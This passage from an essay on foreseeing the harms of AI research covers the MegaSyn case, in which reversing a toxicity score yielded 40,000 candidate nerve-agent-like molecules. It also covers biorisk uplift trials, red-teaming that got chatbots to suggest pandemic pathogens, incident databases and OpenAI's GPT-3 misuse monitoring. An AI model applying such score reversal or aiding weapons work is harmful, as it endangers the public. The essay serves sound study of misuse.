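They also want researchers to consult experts and the people a system might affect, because imagining people's interests is a poor substitute for asking about them. All of this is plausible, but they offer it as a direction for discussion and didn't test whether authors who follow it think of more harms.

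### A drug company's idea

In a much-discussed case, researchers described how for years they had overlooked a way people could misuse their work. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for medicines, mainly for rare diseases. The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, which specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes the conference series as an exchange between science, arms control and international security. The organisers wanted the company to explain how people could misuse drug-discovery AI.

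In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us." Fabio Urbina was a senior scientist at the company, and his co-authors included its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and two specialists in biological and chemical weapons. The company's staff had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought these didn't apply to people who worked on computers. They hadn't thought of misuse even during projects on Ebola and on neurotoxins.

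The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule gains points if the software predicts that it will act on the disease and loses points if it is predicted to be toxic. To prepare for the conference, the team made the software reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX, a nerve agent of which a few milligrams can kill, and other known chemical weapons, although its training data hadn't included these agents. Many of the molecules were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than VX.

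The team had thought of the misuse but hadn't expected it to be so easy. Ekins said in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he had expected a few molecules resembling VX, not thousands, and that he couldn't sleep afterwards. The team decided not to narrow down the list or make any of the molecules. They considered deleting everything and saying nothing, and worried that publishing might "inspire instead of prevent" misuse. They eventually published a warning without the technical details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed further details. When White House officials asked for the list of molecules, Ekins refused.

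In later slides, Ekins asked whether the work should have been done, and recommended weighing benefits and risks before starting. His doubt also applies to other attempts to foresee misuse, because building a demonstration may produce something dangerous, and publishing it may give the idea to someone who would never have had it. Researchers can usually think of a harmful use and write it down at little risk. The Collaborations team could have told the conference, without running the software, that their scoring could be reversed, although fewer people would probably have listened.

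### Why nobody at the company had thought of it

The harmful use was only one change away from the intended one. The software had to predict which molecules were poisonous in order to avoid them, so making it better at designing safe drugs could also make it better at finding dangerous substances. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the company had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX, since such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease.

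The team seems to have missed this because of the company's purpose. They had spent years treating toxicity as a defect to remove, and they explained their naivety by saying they had always aimed to avoid harmful molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from Lentzos's university, quotes another explanation from the paper, that drug designers aren't trained to consider misuse and machine learning research doesn't require it.

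The team resembled the post office engineer, who saw a new device only in terms of the job he already had in mind. Neither of Clarke's original categories fits the case well, because the team, unlike Comte, had all the facts and wasn't refusing to accept an uncomfortable conclusion.

The idea came quickly once an outsider had asked. Urbina told Chemistry World that the team was at first at a loss, but realised "within five minutes" of starting to talk that they could reverse the scoring. They evidently had the knowledge to answer the question but had never asked it. The wording of the invitation probably helped, because the organisers asked how people could misuse the work. If they had asked whether it could do harm, the researchers could easily have said no. The organisers were also arms-control specialists looking at software that predicts toxicity, so they had reason to suspect there was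 an answer. A question from someone without that background might have been less productive.

Some experts found the team's surprise more remarkable than its result. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that reversing the goal should have been a natural test for anyone with such a dataset. He advises a British programme for AI start-ups that asks every company in its first weeks how people might misuse its technology. The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) went further in a blog post, *A different shade of grey*, calling the paper "trivial genius" and claiming that just about anyone who had done this sort of drug design already knew they could reverse a toxicity model.

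Both were commenting after the paper came out, when hindsight bias could have made the idea seem more obvious than it was. Urbina said that he had looked for guidance on the misuse of machine learning in chemistry and found none, and that he had never seen a paper in his area discuss it. This doesn't refute von Csefalvay, because specialists may not bother to write down what they all know. But researchers can know that a score can be reversed without thinking that somebody might reverse it to kill people. Urbina's team must also have known that they could change the sign of a score in their own program, but they hadn't thought of a reason why anyone would want to.

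This is a single case, known mainly from the team's own recollections, and it became famous because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often researchers overlook this kind of misuse. Urbina and colleagues said they didn't know how many of the hundreds of companies using similar software had ever considered the problem.

The case suggests that no fixed list of neglected harms would be enough. Some of the NeurIPS authors thought of war and disaster but overlooked harm to individuals, whereas a company that had spent years protecting individual patients from side effects overlooked chemical weapons. Both groups missed harms that were far from the ones they knew through their work. Clarke similarly concluded from Rutherford's example that the person who knows most about a subject isn't always the best guide to its future, because too much knowledge can "clog the wheels of imagination". But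 the drug designers' knowledge was useful once someone had given them a different question to apply it to.

### A list of molecules is not a weapon

Several experts thought the paper exaggerated the danger. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that it was "a little bit too alarmist". She said that scientists have often tried and failed to make known agents slightly more harmful, and that making a substance that exists only on a computer is harder still. She compared the 40,000 molecules to lists of ingredients for very elaborate cakes, which only an exceptional chef with a full kitchen could work out how to bake. She also told Scientific American that it could be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it would help make a weapon.

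Von Csefalvay added that the software's score left out most of what matters in practice. It couldn't reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost, and a weapon also needs suitable physical properties. Attackers also have little reason to want a new nerve agent, because the old ones are lethal enough. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes about scientific ethics, made the same point to Chemistry World. In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil argued that problems with stability, raw materials and manufacturing are part of the reason AI hasn't produced miracle drugs, and that they would also make a new poison hard to produce.

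Urbina accepted that some of the predictions would be false positives. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as the software predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the team showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that the resulting molecules were toxic. But Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of a weapon.

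The sceptics have a strong case that the software alone wouldn't help an attacker much. But their objections are about how likely the harm is, which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals hadn't considered until the invitation arrived. If a drug designer had thought of reversing the score and then dismissed the danger for von Csefalvay's reasons, other people could have examined her judgement, and she could have revised it if making new molecules became easier.

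## Following a result into use and judging how likely harm is

The experts who doubted that MegaSyn's 40,000 molecules were dangerous based their argument on what would have to happen before the molecules could harm anyone. Any researcher who has thought of a harm her own result might cause has to reason in the same way, by working out how other people might use the result and then judging how likely they are to do harm with it.

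### Multiplying along the chain

Consider a paper that describes how to clone a voice from ten seconds of speech. It will increase fraud only if four things are true:

1. The method works outside the laboratory, on a noisy phone call as well as on a clean studio recording.
2. Someone packages it as a tool that people with no training in machine learning can use.
3. Fraudsters prefer the tool to what they already have, which includes older cloning software and simply phoning people and lying to them.
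4. More fraud happens than would have happened anyway. If fraudsters only switch tools, or if another group was about to publish an equivalent method, the paper has added little.

Suppose the author thinks her method has a 50% chance of working outside the laboratory. If it works, she sees a 40% chance that someone packages it. If someone does, she sees a 30% chance that fraudsters prefer it, and if they do, a 50% chance that extra fraud follows. With these made-up numbers, the chance that her paper increases fraud is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%. If she writes that her work has no foreseeable harm, she will probably turn out to be right.

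Suppose that 100 such papers appear in a year, each with an independent 3% chance of doing harm. The chance that none does harm is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one does is about 95%. On average, three will. If all 100 authors wrote "no foreseeable harm", about 97 of them would be right, but anyone who read their statements as a forecast for the field would be badly misled. Conferences ask authors about their own papers but don't usually ask anyone to estimate the total harm, which a conference or funder could do more easily than any author.

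The 95% figure assumes that each paper's chance of doing harm is independent of the others'. But fraudsters might either take up voice cloning in general or not use it at all. If there is a 70% chance that they don't use it, none of the papers does harm in that case. In the other 30%, each paper has a one-in-ten chance of doing harm, and at least one harmful paper is almost certain. The chance of any harm then falls from 95% to about 30%, but the average is still three harmful papers. A field like this would have no harmful papers in most years and about ten in each bad year.

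The 3% figure is very sensitive to the author's four estimates. Raising each by 20 percentage points increases the product to about 15%, and lowering each by 20 points reduces it to about 0.2%. Hardly anyone could say whether the chance that fraudsters will like a tool that doesn't exist yet is 10%, 30% or 50%, so an honest author might have to report the whole range from 0.2% to 15%. The exercise is still useful because it shows her where to look for better evidence. The estimate of fraudsters' preferences matters most here, since lowering it from 30% to 10% cuts the product by two-thirds.

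Adding steps can also easily make a harm look improbable. The author could split the packaging into finding the paper, rewriting the code and putting it online, give each a 60% chance, and get 22% instead of 40% without having learned anything. But each estimate should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone who has rewritten the code will probably put it online, so 60% is probably too low for that step. Considering only one route also understates the chance of harm, because people could use the voice-cloning method to harass a former partner or fake a politician's speech, and each of these uses has its own chain of steps.

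Accidents often need fewer steps than misuse. For the mistranslated greeting to lead to an arrest, a social network had to deploy the translation software and the police had to trust it, but nobody had to intend harm.

### Testing the links

Researchers can base some of these probabilities on evidence instead of guessing. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about malicious use of general-purpose AI systems into three stages: plausibility (whether the system can do the harmful thing at all), performance (how well it does it) and observed use (whether people actually use it for this).

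To test plausibility, developers mostly rely on red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to get the system to do the harmful thing. One success is enough to show that the harm is plausible. The Collaborations Pharmaceuticals team ran a test much like this when it made its software reward toxicity. Developers can run such tests before release, but failures are hard to interpret because a system that fails today may succeed with a better prompt, extra software tools or a second attempt. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which a model did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath". They suggest leaving a safety margin by treating a system that comes close to doing the harmful thing as able to do it.

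Evidence about performance has to include a comparison with whatever the attacker could use instead. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. Policymakers and journalists took notice, but the exercise didn't test whether the students could have found the same things with a search engine. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a later study by the RAND Corporation that did make this comparison. RAND assigned 45 people at random to plan a biological attack, either with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. The teams with a language model didn't produce significantly better plans. (None of the teams had a model without the internet, so the study couldn't show how far a model alone would have got them.)

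Experiments can sometimes come closer to real use. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which researchers sent letters from supposed constituents to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often, so someone could probably use such letters to fake public opinion. But no one can ethically give a new model to a real propaganda agency to see what happens, or release a pathogen to check that it works.

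Developers and others can study how a system is actually used by monitoring customers, following criminal forums and collecting incidents. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording who uses the system, for what and how often, because forecasts can be wrong about any of these. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. This didn't happen, but criminals used encryption to hide their activities. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes a similar surprise with its language model GPT-3.

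Evidence of use is the most direct, but it comes after release and covers only the people who get caught. It also doesn't show whether the result caused any extra harm. For example, a count of the fraudsters who use a voice-cloning tool doesn't show how many would have committed the same fraud without it.

Researchers usually have the resources only to test whether a misuse is plausible. In a careful impact statement, they could therefore state that a misuse is possible and that nobody has compared it with the alternatives, and explain what such a comparison would involve. This is more useful than a guess at the overall probability. As Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge, none of the stages helps with a misuse that nobody has thought of.

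### Where computer vision papers end up

In some fields, a researcher can find out how others have used earlier papers like hers. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues did this for computer vision, the study of how computers interpret images, in the 2025 *Nature* article "Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology". According to Nature Asia's press summary (2025), they analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference, dating from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, such as their faces, their shopping or the insides of their homes.

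In a statement from her university, Trinity College Dublin, co-author Abeba Birhane described a "general narrative" that only a small portion of computer vision research is harmful. She said the study instead found "pervasive and normalised surveillance".

The usual view has some basis, however. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted papers from 2015 to 2019 by the tasks they described. Only about 5% to 8% of computer vision papers concerned surveillance tasks such as facial recognition or crowd counting. The most common tasks were general-purpose and could improve many kinds of application.

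These findings are compatible, because CSET looked at what papers were about and Kalluri and colleagues looked at what other people did with them. A company's patent for tracking shoppers can cite a paper that improves object detection, even though the paper isn't surveillance research. An author who judges her work by its topic will conclude that surveillance isn't her concern. She might well change her mind if she spent an afternoon looking up the patents that cite similar papers from ten years ago.

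The patent study offers evidence about how often someone tries to turn a computer vision paper into a surveillance technology. It offers much less evidence about who uses the technology or what they would have used otherwise, and it doesn't show how much harm followed. Software that helps a car avoid pedestrians also extracts data about people, and many patents never become products. A patent can also cite a paper that its inventors didn't need. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, so some of it may reflect the growth of the field.

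Kalluri and colleagues also found that papers often call people "objects". Birhane regards this as a way of hiding surveillance, although "object" is also a convenient technical term for anything a program might detect, such as a person or a parked car. Whatever the motive, an author who has spent months writing about "objects" has probably had few occasions to think about what the people being detected would oppose.

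### When nobody can see the whole path

Public records are less helpful when a result passes through several organisations before it reaches anyone. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a hypothetical mental health chatbot at a company. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and working late, and another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and his passing stress ends up as a formal report about a high-priority case.

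The language model's developer could have tested it thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the harm came mostly from how the parts fitted together. Neumann and Singh argue that each organisation can typically see and control only its own part, and that nobody sees the whole. A researcher can't work out the rest just by thinking harder. She would have to ask the other organisations what they do with her work, and she may not get an answer. The company researchers who told Deng and colleagues about non-disclosure agreements couldn't always get one even from their own coworkers.

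The path from a result to its use can also be hard to see because part of it doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed to read in a newspaper that Rutherford had called the idea of atomic power "moonshine". He soon realized that if an element's atoms each gave off two neutrons when struck by one, the reaction could spread from atom to atom and release energy on a huge scale. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and early candidates such as beryllium turned out to be wrong. The discovery he needed came at the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin split uranium.

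Rutherford was right about the reactions he knew. Szilard did better because he asked what would have to be true for the energy to become usable, which gave him a specific discovery to watch for. When he heard that uranium had been split, he understood almost at once what it could mean and began urging other physicists to keep their results quiet. A researcher today can likewise identify the development that would make her result dangerous and watch for it.

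Still, Szilard is famous because an element that could sustain a chain reaction existed. Physicists whose schemes needed a substance that doesn't exist are mostly forgotten, so his example doesn't show how often an idea with a missing step works out. In 1933 it would have been reasonable to take his idea seriously and to think it would probably fail.

### A safety technique that sold well

It's often hardest to judge whether a harm would have happened anyway, even after the event. One much-debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed to make AI safer. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they rate highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that the InstructGPT models began as work on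 alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, rather than as a commercial project. Its customers "overwhelmingly" preferred them.

Late that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI concluded that RLHF, a safety technique, had set off a commercial race and left less time to make AI safe. Nobody had misused the technique. It had made models more commercially valuable by making them do more of what people wanted.

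Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems. He also thought RLHF had added little to the commercial value of language models, since training them to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He believed ChatGPT caused a sensation mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good the models had become, and that people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He guessed that his own work between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

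A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT had about the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. He didn't believe other companies were about to do the same thing. He wrote that Anthropic was the only other laboratory to have set up its own RLHF system for building more capable models, and that many of its staff were the same people.

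Some of the disagreement disappeared when Christiano and the critic compared numbers. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought this money would do perhaps three to five times as much harm per dollar as most AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI.

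Christiano and the critic disagreed about how much of the effect was due to RLHF. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, which he said differed only modestly on similar tasks. Other commenters noted that the models might also differ in their training data. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". He thought this showed what happened without RLHF, but he was relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

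The critic also said that he had warned people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembered it, Christiano had replied that if this were true, people who cared more about capabilities would already be working on it. The critic allowed that he might be misremembering, and his memory is weak evidence after a success this large. Whether or not Christiano said it, researchers in many fields could reassure themselves with this argument, but it is a bad one when the research itself is what shows that a method works. Christiano wrote in his post that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. That could explain why nobody had tried to make money from it, and it means that a successful demonstration was likely to change their minds.

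So at least some people in the field had thought of the harm and could describe how it would come about. They disagreed about its size and what would have happened otherwise, and they still disagreed after the product was out and much more was known.

### Forecasting what AI will be able to do

How likely AI research is to cause harm depends largely on how capable the next models will be, and some past forecasts of this can be checked against results. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict AI models' future scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, models did much better than either group expected. The experts had given probabilities of 21%,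 25% and 44% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters only 9%, 7% and 20%.

A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. The institute later asked a panel to forecast AI scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median forecasts were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best score to be at least 60% by 2030.

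Some forecasts have been more accurate than the ones from 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two tests and fairly close on two others. The only large miss was on Cybench, which measures hacking skill and is the test most relevant to misuse. The forecast there was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents seem to have reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

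Forecasting the next year is also easier than forecasting how people will use a research result in ten years. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of the papers, fewer than half the forecasts came true.

### From a test score to an epidemic

Capability is only one step toward harm, and two studies of biological risk show that experts can underestimate that step while overestimating the next. For the first, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. AI developers use similar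 reasoning to set capability thresholds, the levels at which they promise extra precautions.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested the models available at the time and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

Taken at face value, this should have multiplied the experts' estimate of the risk by five. But a high score on a written test matters to an attacker only if it translates into help in the laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether it does by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. The models dated from mid-2025, and some had their biological safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling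 pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the results beforehand. These were the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
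| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out that the models helped a little. But the median forecast was much too high, implying about 20 successes with language models. The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, made the worst forecasts. Perhaps they had forgotten how long it took them to learn that work. But only 17 virologists took part, so the differences between the groups of forecasters could be partly chance.

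Novices do much better on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models helped people with limited training in biology perform at or above expert level on tasks that needed no laboratory. The same model might therefore look alarmingly useful to an attacker or almost useless, depending on which step of an attack somebody tests. Newer models may also be more useful in the laboratory than the ones in Active Site's trial.

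The trial changed people's overall forecasts only slightly. Before they saw the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards the median was 0.2%. The first figure is oddly low, since AI had by then already matched the virologists on a test, which forecasters in the other study had expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two studies asked different people slightly different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that people may be less alarmed by a new capability when it arrives than they had said they would be.

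The individual forecasts also varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Waiting is unlikely to reveal who was right, because if the risk is 0.3% a year, such an outbreak will happen about once in 330 years. The forecasts about novices are much easier to check. After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

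## Predicted harms compared with recorded harms

Warnings about harm usually lack the dates and numbers that let people check forecasts of test scores and laboratory trials. Researchers can still compare warnings with events in two rough ways. They can sort many warnings and incidents into the same categories and see whether the proportions match, or follow a few well-known warnings for years and see what happened.

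### What developers and researchers warn about

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) sorted developers' warnings, researchers' warnings and actual harms into categories. The developers' warnings came from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the website Hugging Face. The researchers' warnings came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository of 967 risks gathered from 43 mostly academic frameworks. The actual harms were the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025.

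In July 2024, 64,116 of the 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face (14%) had a section on risks or limitations, down from 17% in October 2022. Rao and colleagues suspect that the share fell because more developers now adapt existing models and reuse the original documentation. Of the 2024 sections, 96% were exact duplicates, mainly because 52,983 cards still had the blank standard template. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risk. These cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which Rao and colleagues reduced to 2,863 distinct risks.

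A language model then sorted the risks and incidents into seven categories. Rao and colleagues checked 50 of its decisions about developers' risks and agreed with 84%. The first row of the table combines the category for discrimination or toxic content with the one for technical failures.

| Kind of harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
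| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The researchers' 40% is what remains after the other five rows.)

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). These categories made up 27% and 24% of recorded incidents, just over half in total. Developers can observe both problems while they build and test a model, and some of their warnings were very specific. Examples include trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens" and "biases toward anime female characters".

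The last three rows of the table make up 37% of the risks researchers predicted but only 14% of incidents. Within privacy and security, leaks of personal information and attacks on AI systems each make up 6% of predicted risks, but leaks account for 7% of incidents and attacks for 1%.

Researchers and developers both gave too little weight to malicious use and misinformation. These account for 35% of incidents, but only 23% of the risks researchers named and 14% of developers' mentions of risk. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues think experts overlook such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

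On malicious use, the researchers' figure of 17% is close to the incident figure of 22%. Newspapers may report deepfake scams more readily than other harms, as Li and colleagues suspect, and this alone might explain the difference. It could hardly explain the gap between the incident figure and the developers' 4%. But some developers, such as those who publish programs for sorting product reviews, had little reason to mention fraud, and a few popular voice and image generators may have been used in many of the scams. A fairer test would look only at the model cards of the generators that scammers used, but incident reports often don't name the generator.

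### Why matching categories isn't foresight

The shares in the table measure how often people mention a harm, not recall, which is the fraction of recorded harms that someone predicted. A harm can make up a small share of the warnings even if people predicted it well. Malicious use accounts for four percent of the 37,401 mentions, or about 1,500. If a single developer had described how criminals would clone an executive's voice to order a bank transfer, that harm would count as predicted, even if thousands of other cards discussed bias.

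A warning can also fall into the right category without predicting a specific harm. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues discuss this as a risk of malicious use and note that it is too vague to help prevent harm. Other model cards included warnings that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". Counting warnings this vague as predictions would overstate how well developers foresee harms.

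Many of the warnings may also have come after the harms. Hugging Face had 32,111 model cards in October 2022, so over 90% of the cards in the study are newer. Some of the incidents date from the 2010s, including an image search that showed a Barbie doll as the first female "CEO" and a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. A developer who warned of biased images in 2024 could already have read news reports about them. Between the two dates, malicious use quadrupled as a share of developers' risks. This looks more like a reaction to events than foresight, although Rao and colleagues attribute it to the growing number of models that handle images and sound.

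Testing foresight would require choosing a set of models, saving their cards on the day of release, and following the same models for several years. Rao and colleagues didn't do this, so their results can't show whether developers who wrote careful cards had anticipated how their own models would be used.

Incident databases rarely record slow harms, such as economic and environmental ones, so the researchers' extra attention to these harms doesn't mean they raised false alarms. Rao and colleagues call the researchers' concern forward-looking for this reason. That is generous, because the incident database would look the same if the researchers were simply wrong. Employment and energy statistics would test these warnings better than incident reports. Other risks on the researchers' list may come only with AI systems that don't exist yet.

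### What caused the recorded harms

Li and colleagues' study of 499 incidents involving generative AI helps explain why developers wrote so little about misuse. The way people used the system contributed to the harm in 301 incidents, while problems in development and testing contributed in 118. Most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system. For example, criminals impersonated executives to defraud their companies, and other users made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. The most common source of harm to users was hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact.

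A developer who tests her own model will probably notice that it hallucinates, because she experiences the problem herself, but she won't meet the stranger whose face somebody puts into a pornographic video. To foresee some harms, she would also have to predict two mistakes. For example, when lawyers presented invented information in court, Li and colleagues usually blamed both the model that had produced it and the person who hadn't checked it.

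Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analyzed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Most of the harm fell on the person using the system, and most of it wasn't malicious. Li and colleagues argue that generative AI changed this pattern. If they are right, a developer who had carefully studied past incidents before releasing an image generator would have prepared for the wrong victims. The history of earlier technology is still some of the best evidence developers have, but it is weaker when a new system lets many more people do something that used to require skill.

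Li and colleagues sorted the harms into 41 kinds and found only one that earlier lists had missed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", as when several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online submission forms. The result suggests that experts collectively miss few broad types of harm, but it makes their foresight look better than it was, because some of the earlier lists drew on incident reports. It also doesn't show that any particular developer had thought of the other 40.

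Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Georgetown research centre CSET, examined causes in a random sample of 200 incidents involving AI of every kind. In 89 of them (45%), the AI system failed, for example by making errors or producing biased results. Rao and colleagues assigned only 24% to technical failures, but they put bias in a separate category. With discrimination and toxic content added, their figure is 51%.

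In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or had built one to do harm. For questions about foresight, the difference is crucial. People who make an app for creating fake nude photographs of real women know what it will do, so a count of malicious uses overstates how much harm developers could have prevented by thinking ahead. (They might still have foreseen that others would build harmful apps on top of their models. In the cases of fake intimate images where Li and colleagues could identify the tool, it used a model that anyone could download and modify.)

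Some of Hoffmann's other cases involve systems that worked as intended. Starbucks used software to match workers' shifts to expected customer numbers. The resulting schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, which made workers' income hard to predict. Chicago police installed microphones that detect gunfire. A 2024 evaluation found that the system sent officers out about 70 times a day, and that they then responded more slowly to emergency calls. An engineer could have tested either product thoroughly without finding the problem, because the harm came from how Starbucks and the police used correct output.

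Other harms were easy to foresee from what was already happening. A company that ran English tests for people applying for British visas used voice recognition to catch people who took the test for someone else. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Staff still declared more than half of these tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deporting people.

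Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many incidents involved simple, specialised software. The incidents show that weak systems can do harm, but not how often, because the database doesn't record how many such systems are in use without incident.

Developers could settle some of these questions by explaining what they had expected. Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have recorded official responses from the organisations that developed or deployed the systems involved. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, only 5.8% of new incidents have had such a response.

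### OpenAI prepares for propaganda and meets spam

OpenAI has described the harms it expected in more detail than most developers have. It announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but initially withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It was especially worried about influence operations, in which a government or other group secretly tries to manipulate public opinion. In June 2020 it began letting outsiders use the larger GPT-3, but only through an online service where it could monitor customers and cut off those who broke its rules.

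OpenAI wrote its rules for GPT-3 and set up its monitoring mainly for the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model, and their purposes went well beyond disinformation. Some were using it to advertise dubious medical products, and others to role-play racist fantasies. The company had to adapt both its rules and its monitoring.

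OpenAI "didn't anticipate" some of the misuses, and it anticipated others but didn't expect them to be so common. It didn't specify which group the medical spam belonged to, only that the spam hadn't featured as prominently as influence operations in its early assessments. The company may therefore have thought of spam but misjudged how likely it was. If so, the mistake would have been easy to avoid, because spammers had been selling dubious pills by email for decades and had an obvious use for machine-written text.

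OpenAI also limited the length of text that GPT-3 could produce, on the theory that influence operations would use it to write long misleading articles like those that earlier operations had paid people to write. It then ran a small trial in which some customers could generate longer text, and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

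OpenAI made a different kind of mistake before it released GPT-3. Its staff knew that a language model could repeat offensive text, but they hadn't planned for this one to reach the public. OpenAI admitted that it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project rather than a product, and had therefore filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

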